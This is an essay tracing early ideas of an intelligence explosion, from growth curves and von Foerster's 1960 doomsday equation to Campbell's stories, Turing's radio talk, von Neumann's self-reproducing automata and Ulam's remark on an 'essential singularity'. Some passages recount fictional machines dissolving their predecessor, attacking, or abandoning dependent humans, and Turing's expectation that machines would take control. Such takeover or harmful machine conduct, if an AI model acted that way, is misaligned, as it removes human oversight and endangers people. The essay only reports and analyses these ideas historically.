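# Early precursors of the intelligence explosion: Ulam, Poul Anderson and Stanisław Lem

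## What a break in the history of intelligence would be

Between the 1930s and the early 1980s, a few mathematicians and science-fiction writers described a coming break in history, after which intelligence, or the technology it produces, would no longer develop as before. Stanisław Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician who worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, wrote one much-quoted sentence about an approaching "singularity" in human affairs. Poul Anderson, an American science-fiction writer, wrote stories from the late 1940s on in which intelligence rises above its old level. Stanisław Lem, a Polish novelist and essayist, asked in 1964 whether science could keep growing and whether people could build a machine smarter than themselves, and he later wrote a book in the voice of such a machine.

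In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines that are better at design build still better machines. Vernor Vinge, an American novelist and computer scientist, later made "technological singularity" a familiar term for a point past which earlier experience no longer guides prediction. Only then did readers look back and group Ulam, Anderson and Lem as precursors. That label is a little risky, because it suggests that the early writers had a rough version of one idea that later writers finished, when the later idea is really several different ideas.

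Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, separated them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder version of it.

He associated the school of accelerating change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It holds that technology helps to make more technology, so the last fifty years are a poor guide to how much the next fifty will bring. In the bold version, the acceleration follows a smooth curve that forecasters can use to predict dates, including that of the first artificial intelligence.

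Vinge's school is about what people can know about the future. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something smarter does that work, the results will differ in kind from what people are used to. The bold version adds a prediction horizon, meaning that a less intelligent observer can foresee nothing of what more intelligent agents will do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, since anyone who could predict its next move would have to play at its level. The example doesn't fully support the bold version, because a spectator who cannot guess a much stronger player's next move can still predict who will win.

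Good's school, which is also Yudkowsky's, is about a cause. Intelligence makes technology, and if technology can in turn raise intelligence, the result is a self-improvement loop. In the bold version of the claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process surges until it meets physical limits. The surge depends on that average being above one. At 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all before the chain dies out, whereas at 1.1 each round is on average a tenth larger than the one before.

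Any of these claims can hold while the others fail. World population growth accelerated for centuries without any change in human brains, and for a time its curve was regular enough to forecast from. A single mind far above the human level would create a prediction horizon without any acceleration, even if it never built a successor. And a loop can run slowly or fade out. An answer on the Effective Altruism Forum gives examples from the recent debate. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary human work on AI may bring large leaps in ability before any self-improvement, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still expects a slow takeoff.

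Yudkowsky pointed out that the bold versions contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to 2099. They are claiming to see beyond the prediction horizon, and also assuming that machines that think at the speed of transistors will advance at the pace of human engineers.

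### Growth with an end date and without one

The word "accelerating" is ambiguous, but a little mathematics makes it much clearer. Let x be the quantity that is growing, x0 its initial size and k a constant.

In exponential growth, the speed of growth is proportional to size (dx/dt = kx), so x = x0·e^(kt) and the doubling time is constant. The curve gets steeper without limit, but its value is finite at every date. No date is special, because the "knee" people see in the graph moves when they change the scale.

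In hyperbolic growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its square: dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·x0), a finite-time singularity. The extra factor of x, compared with exponential growth, means that a larger quantity grows by a larger percentage, as it would if every new researcher made all the existing ones more productive.

The S-shaped curve adds a ceiling L, set by some resource that runs short: dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L). Growth starts out nearly exponential, is fastest when x reaches half of L, and then levels off. Lem thought the growth of science would have to slow in this way. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the moment of fastest development, just before the slowing. Yudkowsky objected that this was only a definition, with no argument about what would follow.

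With x0 = 1, k = 0.1 per year and a ceiling of 10, the three curves run as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.15 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.32 |
| 50 | 148 | no meaning | 9.43 |

In year 5, halfway to the singularity, the curves are still close together, and an observer with rough data could hardly tell which one the world was on. The exponential and the S-shaped curve are hard to tell apart even in year 10.

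The values in the hyperbolic column double after 5 years, then after another 2.5, then after another 1.25. A popular argument about machines has the same form. If the first generation of machines takes two years to design the second, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the intervals are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on. No matter how many generations are added, the total never exceeds four years, which is twice the first interval.

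The sum is correct, but the twentieth design would have to be finished in two minutes, including any building and testing. The halving also has to continue, though a weaker ratio would also work if it stayed fixed. If each design took nine tenths as long as the last, the end date would come after ten times the first interval. But if the nth generation took 1/n of the first interval, the intervals would be 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and so on. The first two are the same as before and each design is still quicker than the last, but the total grows without limit, so there is no end date. Something like this would happen if designers made the easy improvements first. Unlimited generations also don't guarantee unlimited ability, because if the gain from each generation halves as well, all the gains together come to no more than twice the first.

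### A singularity with a date: 13 November 2026

The date set by one hyperbolic forecast has already arrived. In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The paper was about the size of the human population, not machines.

The authors started from the exponential equation, dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a its growth rate. Students of populations often let a fall as numbers rise and crowding sets in, which produces the S-shaped curve and works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues turned this round. People communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might protect and feed itself better, and a would then rise with N. They set a = a0·N^(1/k), with a0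 a constant, and integration gave

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where t is the date and t0 is "doomsday", the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s, and found t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. Since k is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbolic curve: about 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The estimates lay within roughly 7 percent of it.

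The predicted day, 13 November 2026, has now passed. It corresponds to the fraction 0.87 of the year and was also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke and that a margin of five and a half years either way could not support such precision.

Here is what the formula gives for the start of three years, with the actual population beside it.

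| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | under 8 billion |

The actual figure for 1960 comes from Gibbs, and the figure for 2000 comes from GeoRank, a statistics site that draws on United Nations data. The bound for 2020 follows from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which dates the UN's announcement of the eight-billionth person to 15 November 2022. The forecast for 2020 is too high even allowing for the margin of error. With doomsday moved to its latest date, in 2032, and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 15 billion.

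For a long time, though, the formula predicted population well. Some readers of *Science* called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and its authors defended it. In the 1960s and 1970s the hyperbola was more accurate than the standard projections, which were repeatedly too low. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population ahead of the formula even in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates the first loss of accuracy to about 1993. Both can be right if the curve was just then catching up with the actual population.

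The slowdown was visible much earlier in the growth rate than in the total population. The formula requires a rate of k/(t0 − t), which works out at 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2 percent in 1977, 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the real rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in 1963 and had dropped below 1 percent by 2020. Population was therefore growing faster than the formula required in the early 1960s, and the lead it built up kept the total near the hyperbola for some thirty years after the rate began to fall. Anyone studying a hyperbolic curve in another field would do well to check the growth rate before the total.

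According to Cohen, whom Gibbs quotes, the rate turned because people chose to have fewer children, which von Foerster had not allowed for. Births per woman fell from 4.70 in 1960 to 2.75 in 2000 and 2.32 in 2020, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. The economist Javier Birchenall argued in an essay for *Science*, summarised in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), that the mathematics was sound but that it was a mistake to treat the conditions of one period as permanent. He adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

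In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) repeated the fit with newer data. If the population N grows hyperbolically, 1/N plotted against time is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. He found a nearly straight line from the eighteenth century to 2000, which would reach zero in 2030. Growth was slower before 1700, so the hyperbola did not fit the full two thousand years of history that its authors believed it described. After 2000 the points bend away from the line, and Yakovenko therefore forecast a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of an infinite population. That forecast may also prove wrong, since the UN count that DataReportal gives for October 2025 is already 8.25 billion (he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower), and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak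 of 10.6 billion in 2092.

It would be unfair to treat von Foerster as a failed prophet. Luis Rocha, who discussed the 1960 paper with him, remembers it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek way to show that people should limit population growth before finite resources did. The paper's text supports this. After joking that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", it proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. Nobody built one for the whole world, but the global birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half.

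## Machines that build better machines: Campbell, Turing and von Neumann, 1932 to 1951

In von Foerster's formula, growth sped up because more people made each other more productive. A self-improvement loop among machines can run without more people. John W. Campbell, an American science-fiction writer, published stories about such loops in 1932 and 1935. In the late 1940s John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, worked out how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Around 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the foundations of computer science, told radio listeners that thinking machines would soon overtake them. All of this came before Ulam's sentence about a "singularity".

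### Campbell's two stories

*Amazing Stories* printed Campbell's *The Last Evolution* in its August 1932 issue. The narrator is F-2, a machine, and most of the action takes place in the year 2538. By then machines do all the necessary work, and most people fill their time with games. Only about two million people are left, down from almost ten billion in 2100. Invaders arrive from another star with a beam that kills every living thing but does nothing to machines.

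The machines defend Earth by improving their own design, in four steps:

1. A science-machine, X-5638, works out how the invaders' force-screen operates and builds one for itself on the spot. Roal, a human scientist, remarks that people need thousands of years to change themselves that much.
2. Nearly all the machines work together on F-1, a new kind of brain that holds everything people and machines have learned in six centuries. They finish it in a day.
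3. F-1 builds F-2, which is half the size of a man, has unlimited memory and runs on the annihilation of matter. The effort burns out F-1's generators. F-2 decides that repairs are not worth the trouble, because its own type is better, and dissolves F-1.
4. F-2 builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and uses it to make a mind out of pure force. This mind tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient, and attacks. F-2 destroys it and tries again, and the next one is friendly. It doubles its own size and sends the invaders home without killing any of them.

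By the fourth step, the invaders have already killed all life on Earth except Roal and his colleague Trest, despite the machines' efforts to save humanity. The two men survive because F-2 protected them with a screen it had invented that day. Roal takes the loss calmly and calls man a parasite who would have held the machines back.

Machine improvement in this story still depends on a human being. Campbell gives people a quick, illogical imagination and machines a slow logic that always reaches the answer eventually, and the two largest jumps both start from a hint of Roal's. F-1 begins with his thoughts about hydrogen, and F-2 makes the force-mind because Roal has just described one. After the last two humans die, the force-minds multiply into countless millions over some 125,000 years, but F-2 mentions no further change in their design. It calls them eternal and omniscient, which would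 leave nothing to improve. Campbell may not have meant the loss of human imagination to be the reason improvement stops, but his own account of how machines invent things implies that it should stop without that imagination.

In *The Machine*, a machine improves itself without a human adviser. According to Telltale Books, Campbell published the story in *Astounding* in February 1935 under the pen name Don A. Stuart, as the first of three linked stories. The inhabitants of another planet have built thinking machines, and they give one of them the job of designing a better one. Progress is slow at first, but the machine also improves itself as it works, which makes it better at the job, so its progress keeps accelerating.

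Campbell describes the full self-improvement loop thirty years before Good's paper, but he only assumes that it works. He gives no reason to think the next improvement won't be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty rises in proportion to the machine's ability, each improvement takes as long as the one before it, and progress doesn't speed up.

The Machine later comes to Earth, where it looks after people so well that they forget how to look after themselves. It then leaves for their own good. The food supply stops, many people die in the disorder, and the survivors have to start again with very little. Nothing technical stops the Machine from improving, and it may continue to do so elsewhere. In both stories, comfort causes people to decline long before the catastrophe. Campbell seems to have worried more about idleness than about hostile machines.

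Campbell did not call any of this a singularity, but later readers did, as in the title of a 2009 blog review, *John W Campbell, Jr's "The Last Evolution" (short story, singularity, free)*. Campbell also has a fairly direct connection to Poul Anderson, because *Astounding*, which he began editing in 1937, went on to print several of Anderson's early stories.

### Turing's talk on the radio

Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. Each week a guest spoke and a panel replied. The panel's regular members included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

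Turing dealt early on with an objection based on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. It seems to follow that every reliable machine will fail on some problem that a mathematician could solve. Turing accepted that there would be such problems. But he said that mathematicians make mistakes, and he thought this came with their ability to hit on entirely new methods. A machine that could also make mistakes might have the same ability.

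Turing proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. Experience would turn it into a much more elaborate one, under a teacher who knew nothing about its inner workings. Once machine thinking had started, he expected that "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and referred to *Erewhon* (1872), the novel that Samuel Butler developed from his 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. In the novel, people destroy their machinery after a philosopher warns that it may evolve consciousness and enslave them (Ascher, 1962, *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*).

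Turing expected religious opposition like that Galileo had met, as well as opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He thought the intellectuals would probably be wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.

His two reasons better support the claim that machines would overtake people than the claim that they would do so quickly. Human knowledge also outlasts the people who hold it, through books and universities, and scholars talk to each other too. An immortal machine saves the time each generation spends catching up. Someone who studies for 25 years and then works for 40 spends about 38 percent of that time catching up. If they didn't need to study first, the same 65 years would hold about 1.6 times as much work, which is a large gain but comes only once. An expert with two centuries of experience might see things that nobody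 can see in forty years, and Turing may have had something like this in mind. But he gave no reason for progress to keep getting faster, and his machines don't design other machines.

Turing had come closer to that in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where he suggested that a machine could help to write its own programs and alter them after observing the results. He also compared minds to atomic piles. In most minds, he wrote, an idea from outside produces on average less than one further idea, like a neutron in a pile below critical size. A few minds are "super-critical" and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be super-critical too, but did not claim to have proved that it could. The bold version of Good's school depends on the same kind of average, but counts improvements to the machine instead of ideas.

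### Why a builder seems bound to make something simpler

A machine that learns is still the machine that people built. If it is to build its own successor, there is an older difficulty to get past, which von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, set out at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948. (An automaton, in his sense, is any machine that works by fixed rules, and he included living organisms.)

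If automaton A can build automaton B, A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to read that description and carry it out. A therefore has to be more complicated than B, just as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. B can in turn build only something simpler than itself, and after enough generations the line ends in machines that can't build anything. If this argument is sound, Campbell's Machine could never have made its first improvement.

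Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced much more complicated organisms from simple ones. Von Neumann thought too little was known about how organisms work for biology to settle the matter. He wanted an example he could specify completely.

Von Neumann drew on Turing's work of twelve years earlier. Turing had shown that a single "universal" machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, even one twice its size, if its tape contains a description of that machine. The description holds the extra complexity, so the universal machine doesn't have to change. But Turing's machine printed marks on tape, and he needed one that built other machines.

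Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which simple parts float in large numbers, with a dozen kinds being enough. In talks to friends in June 1948 he had described eight kinds, including girders, "muscles" that contract, organs that weld or cut, and a few logical switches. The choice of parts matters because parts as elaborate as whole organisms would remove the problem by definition, while single atoms would obscure it with the details of physics.

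The self-reproducing machine has three components:

- **A**, the constructor, reads an instruction and builds whatever it describes out of the floating parts.
- **B**, the copier, duplicates any instruction without acting on it.
- **C**, the control, makes A build and B copy, then puts the copied instruction into the new machine and sets it loose.

The three together form D, which does nothing without an instruction. When an instruction describing D is inserted, A builds a new D, B copies the instruction, and C puts the copy into the new D. This leaves two complete machines, each with its own instruction, and each can repeat the process.

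The solution uses the instruction twice, once as orders to follow and once as an object to copy. An instruction that described the whole machine, itself included, would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's instruction describes only D, and the machine copies the instruction into its offspring without needing to interpret it. The procedure isn't circular, because D already exists when someone writes the instruction for it. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene and the copying to the duplication of genetic material, five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

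### The complexity threshold and the word "explosive"

So far the offspring is only as complicated as its parent. To get something more complicated, von Neumann gave D an instruction that describes both D and another device, F. D then builds D + F, which has more parts than D. This refutes the rule that a builder must be more complicated than its product.

From this he concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. In the 1948 lecture he said that beyond this minimum level complication can become "self-supporting and even increasing". He put it more strongly in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966, after von Neumann's death, as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. In them he described a critical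 size above which "the phenomenon of synthesis, if properly arranged, can become explosive", meaning that each automaton would produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Critical size is also a term used for nuclear weapons, which he had worked on at Los Alamos.

He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts and admitted that he had no good estimate. The largest computer of the time, the ENIAC, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes. He put the human brain at ten billion neurons. (Tubes and neurons are not the parts he had in mind, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.)

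The word "explosive" promises more than the construction delivers, as a look at the next few generations makes clear.

| Generation | Machine | What its instruction describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D + F |
| 1 | D + F | D + F |
| 2 | D + F | D + F |
| 3 | D + F | D + F |

Complexity rises once and then stays level. The plan for F was also in the reservoir from the start, because somebody had written it and put it into the first machine. Von Neumann acknowledged that a larger product needs a larger instruction. His construction therefore proves that a machine with the right plans can build a more complicated machine. For an explosion, every generation would have to get better plans than the last, but A, B and C only read and copy plans and never write them.

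The lectures do include one source of new plans, random changes to the instruction. A change in the part that describes A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile, but a change in the part for F produces a different device, F′, which all later generations inherit. This allows slow evolution, but nothing in the scheme makes F′ better than F, so progress would require some form of selection.

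The process could also be explosive in the number of machines. If a machine needs a month to build a copy, and every copy starts building immediately, their number doubles monthly and passes a million after twenty months. This growth is only exponential, because nothing in the design shortens the building time, and it would level off as the floating parts ran short. Von Neumann assumed a practically unlimited supply of parts and left fuel and energy for later.

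Breakdowns are a further obstacle. Burks points out in a footnote that, for a given failure rate per part, a more complex machine is more likely to suffer a fatal failure. Suppose one part in a million is defective and a single defect ruins the machine. A machine of a million parts then works about 37 percent of the time, and one of ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Von Neumann spent much of the lectures on this problem. He thought organisms survive because they can reorganise themselves around a failure, which the machines of his day could not do. To meet his condition "if properly arranged", a design would have to overcome all these obstacles.

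### From complexity to intelligence

Von Neumann's definition of "complication" gives some support to reading "more complex" as "more intelligent". For him, an object was more complicated if it could do more difficult and involved things, not if it was more intricate. He called this "the potentiality to do things". If each generation were more complicated in that sense, it would be more capable than its parent.

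But von Neumann admitted that he could not measure complication in that sense. He counted parts instead, which he called the crudest possible standard, and warned that the subject would stay vague until somebody found the right definition. He had shown that a machine could reproduce itself and pass on an addition, but bacteria do both without thinking. By his own rough figures, a machine could cross the threshold with perhaps a thousandth as many parts as the brain has neurons. His argument also doesn't establish how fast machines would improve, since a machine that builds a more complicated successor may take longer over it than its parent did.

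Von Neumann returned to the question in a manuscript of 1952 and 1953, which makes up the second part of the 1966 book. He listed five problems, including whether automata can construct other automata and whether they can reproduce themselves, and promised a positive answer to both of these. The last problem was whether automata that build automata can progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less efficient to more efficient ones. He did not promise the same for this problem, because he thought it needed a clearer formulation, above all of what "efficiency" means. An intelligence explosion depends on the part about efficiency. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he regarded self-reproduction and evolution as a way to get complex automata that could solve real problems.

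The loop Good described needs a machine that can design a better machine than itself and then get it built. Von Neumann had gone a long way towards solving the problem of construction. Design was the harder problem, and Campbell had only assumed, as a premise, that a machine could do it. Turing described an educated machine that might one day be clever enough to design a better one, but in the radio talk he did not give it that task.

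Ulam knew von Neumann's work on these machines at first hand. When von Neumann described the reservoir of floating parts to him, Ulam suggested using a regular grid of cells instead, because it would be easier to treat mathematically, and von Neumann adopted the idea. In his new version, each cell of an endless square grid is in one of 29 states and responds to its four neighbours. A self-reproducing machine is a pattern that builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the grid. Von Neumann seems to have stopped work on it in 1953, before finishing the design, and Burks completed it for the book.

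## Ulam's sentence about an "essential singularity", 1957 to 1958

Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, aged 53, and the American Mathematical Society asked Ulam to write about him for its *Bulletin*. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) is mostly about mathematics, but its first pages describe the man. On page 5 Ulam recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. He writes that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Past that point, in his view, "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

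Ulam says nothing more about the singularity there, and the next sentence is about von Neumann's sense of humour. The sentence before it gives a little context, describing von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less because people's interests could change and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The paragraph is therefore about what people will care about in the future, and it doesn't mention machines.

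Ulam quoted the worry about science as von Neumann's own words, but he mentioned the singularity without quotation marks or "he said". He didn't say who used the word, or even who took part in the conversation, although Ulam was presumably there.

Later writers were less careful about attribution and dates. Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), credited von Neumann with the term. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points out that Forbes printed the whole sentence as von Neumann's and dated it 1958, a year after his death. To turn it into a quotation, someone had to cut Ulam's opening words about a conversation and change "gives" to "give". Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* dates the conversation to 1958, but it could have taken place at any time between 1935, when the two men first met, and von Neumann's death in 1957.

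The word "singularity" may have been von Neumann's. Right after the sentence, Ulam says that von Neumann liked to make ironical comments on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", with the humour of statements true only of an empty set. (Mathematicians count "every unicorn in Princeton plays chess" as true, because there are no unicorns there to make it false.) An "essential singularity in history" sounds like one of these comments, so it may have been half a joke. But Ulam was a mathematician too, and he applies another mathematical term to history on the next page. Nobody can now settle whose word it was.

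### The draft and the printed text

On 30 December 1957 Ulam sent a draft to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who now directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. Their exchange is in the Institute's archive (Oppenheimer and Ulam 1958). Ulam called the draft tentative, said he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, and asked what to leave out or add. The sentence about the singularity is on page 8, word for word as the *Bulletin* later printed it. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January 1958 that he liked the alternation between the intimate and the formal and would not change a word.

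Ulam changed other wording before the *Bulletin* received the final text on 8 February, a year to the day after von Neumann's death. In the draft, he wrote that Princeton in the 1930s had quite possibly the greatest concentration of brains in mathematics and physics at any time and place, which he changed to one of the greatest. He also replaced "divination of new truths" with "intuition of new truths" and added a story about driving past Civil War battlefields. Although he revised these pages and toned down at least one exaggeration, he left the sentence about the singularity unchanged. Perhaps he was satisfied with it, or perhaps he didn't think it important enough to reconsider.

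### Poles and essential singularities

"Essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form z = x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and mathematicians picture it as a point on a plane, x units to the right and y units up. A singularity is a point where an otherwise smooth function is undefined or not smooth. Some singularities can be removed by giving the function a suitable value at that point. Any other isolated singularity, meaning one with no others arbitrarily close to it, is either a pole or an essential singularity.

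The function 1/z has a pole at zero, meaning that it grows without limit as z approaches zero from any direction. The hyperbolic growth curve also has a pole, at its end date. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero, and its behavior near zero depends on the direction of approach. The table gives the size of each function at two distances from zero.

| Approach to zero | 1/z at 0.1 | 1/z at 0.01 | e^(1/z) at 0.1 | e^(1/z) at 0.01 |
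|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 10 | 100 | about 22,000 | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| From the left | 10 | 100 | 0.000045 | 3.7 × 10^−44 |
| From straight above | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

As z approaches 0 from the right, e^(1/z) grows much faster than any hyperbola. From the left, it shrinks to zero. From above, its size stays at 1, but its value moves around a circle in the complex plane faster and faster and never settles.

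The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that inside any circle around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely many times, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z) the exception is 0. The function equals 1, for instance, at points directly above zero at a distance of 1/(2πn) for every positive whole number n (0.159, 0.080, 0.053 and so on), and it equals 5 or minus a million infinitely often at other points. Someone who knows only that z lies within a billionth of zero knows that 1/z has a magnitude greater than a billion, but knows nothing about e^(1/z) except that it isn't 0.

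### Forecasting as analytic continuation

On page 6 Ulam calls von Neumann's knowledge of history unbelievably detailed and says it shaped von Neumann's views of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". The draft has "analytic prolongation", which is close to the French term, *prolongement analytique*. Ulam replaced it with the usual English term, so he evidently had the mathematical idea in mind.

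Analytic continuation is a strict kind of extrapolation. If a function is analytic, meaning that it has a derivative at every point of a region in the complex plane, its values on any small patch determine its values everywhere it can be extended. For example, the series 1 + z + z² + z³ + … has a sum only when z is less than 1 away from zero, and that sum is 1/(1 − z). At z = 2 the series becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which has no sum, but the formula 1/(1 − z) continues the function there and gives −1.

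A mathematician without the formula can proceed in steps. The series around a point converges as far as the nearest singularity, which here is at z = 1. The series around 0 therefore reaches a distance of 1, a new series around 0.5 reaches 0.5, and one around 0.9 reaches only 0.1. Someone who keeps moving straight toward 1 can get as close as they like but will never pass it.

If von Neumann's forecasting was a kind of continuation, then a singularity in history would be where such forecasts stop working. On this reading, Ulam meant that the past will cease to be a guide, not that anything becomes infinite, which is close to the modest claim of Vinge's school. Miessler's *What the Singularity Actually Means* similarly treats the idea as "the place where measurement gives out". There is good support for this reading. "Continuation" and "singularity" come from the same branch of mathematics,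 and Ulam used both about von Neumann, only a page apart. Picard's theorem also makes an essential singularity a better image of unpredictability than a pole, near which one at least knows that the function is huge.

### Doubts about the strict reading

"Some essential singularity" could simply mean a fundamental break, since "essential" also has an ordinary meaning outside complex analysis. Ulam uses it in that sense in the same obituary when he mentions the "essential consequences" of a spherical bomb design, and von Neumann did the same in 1955 when he wrote of "an essential safety factor". The word "some" also makes the phrase sound casual.

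The strict sense also doesn't fit the end of the sentence very well, because a path can go round an isolated singularity. With the series above, a mathematician can move the centre off the straight line and reach z = 2 in a few steps through the plane. The function e^(1/z) is well behaved on the far side of zero, with a value of about 0.37 at z = −1, and a path round either side leads to the same result. Human affairs that "could not continue" would need a stronger barrier, such as a natural boundary, a curve along which singularities lie so close together that no path can pass between them. The circle of radius 1 is such a boundary for the series z + z² + z⁴ + z⁸ + ….

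This objection is weaker than it looks. Going round a singularity in time would require dates with an imaginary part, and history moves only along the real line. On that line, a forecaster cannot extrapolate past a pole either, so "essential" adds little to the claim that extrapolation fails. The word also doesn't rule out infinite speed. As the table shows, a single line can lead into an essential singularity through an explosion, a collapse or an endless oscillation, and one can't tell from the term alone which to expect.

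A more basic difficulty is that history need not be analytic. Consider a quantity that equals zero up to time 0 and e^(−1/t) afterwards. It rises so gently at first that the curve has no corner or jump, and all its derivatives at time 0 are zero. At t = 0.1 it is only 0.000045, but at t = 1 it has reached 0.37. An observer with perfect records up to time 0 would forecast zero for ever. This break comes without warning, whereas the progress Ulam describes "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. Ulam himself says later in the obituary that the theory of analytic functions had become inadequate for physics, since quantum theory needed probabilities. It's hard to believe he thought history was more regular than physics, and his phrase "a sort of" suggests that he didn't.

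Finally, Ulam wrote that "human affairs" could not continue, not that forecasts of them would fail. The extrapolation reading may well be right about how a mathematician would come to choose the word "singularity", but the sentence describes a change in how people live. Loosely paraphrased, life is changing faster and faster and seems to be heading for a point after which it will be different in kind. The sentence gives no date, no rate of growth, and no reason to believe that the appearance is correct.

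Von Neumann's record as a forecaster is a reason to distrust appearances of this sort. Ulam says that most of von Neumann's guesses about the lead-up to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, were "amazingly correct". After 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and he was wrong. His forecasts failed at about the time nuclear weapons arrived, but instead of blaming a break in history, Ulam suspects that his friend took too purely rational a view of events, perhaps because he relied too much on game theory, the mathematical study of strategy that he had helped to found.

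### What von Neumann feared in 1955

Von Neumann gave his own view of where technology was heading in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay published in *Fortune* in June 1955. The magazine had asked prominent people, including the Chief Justice and a presidential candidate, to imagine America in 1980. According to The Free Press, most of them expected a fabulous future, but von Neumann's essay was an exception.

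Von Neumann's argument starts with a feedback loop. The industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, easier control of what people and machines do, and faster communications, and each of these made the other two more effective. He thought human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so armies, businesses and governments mostly used the extra speed to do larger things over a larger area in the same time, rather than to finish sooner.

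That can go on only until the area runs out. An operation that has to be over within a day can extend 1,200 kilometres from its starting point at 50 kilometres an hour, and 2,400 at 100 kilometres an hour. At a little over 830 kilometres an hour it can extend 20,000 kilometres, and no place on Earth is further away. Any further gain in speed has to shorten the time, and people can't shorten their reactions to match.

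Von Neumann believed the world had reached this limit or was very near it. By 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to defend themselves, and he expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. A minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone had time to devise a defence.

Von Neumann thought the room that used to absorb the shocks of technological progress had run out. He saw no limit on technological progress "as such", so the limit in his argument, unlike the ceiling of an S-shaped curve, doesn't stop growth. He expected progress to speed up further and do more damage because there was nowhere left for it to spread.

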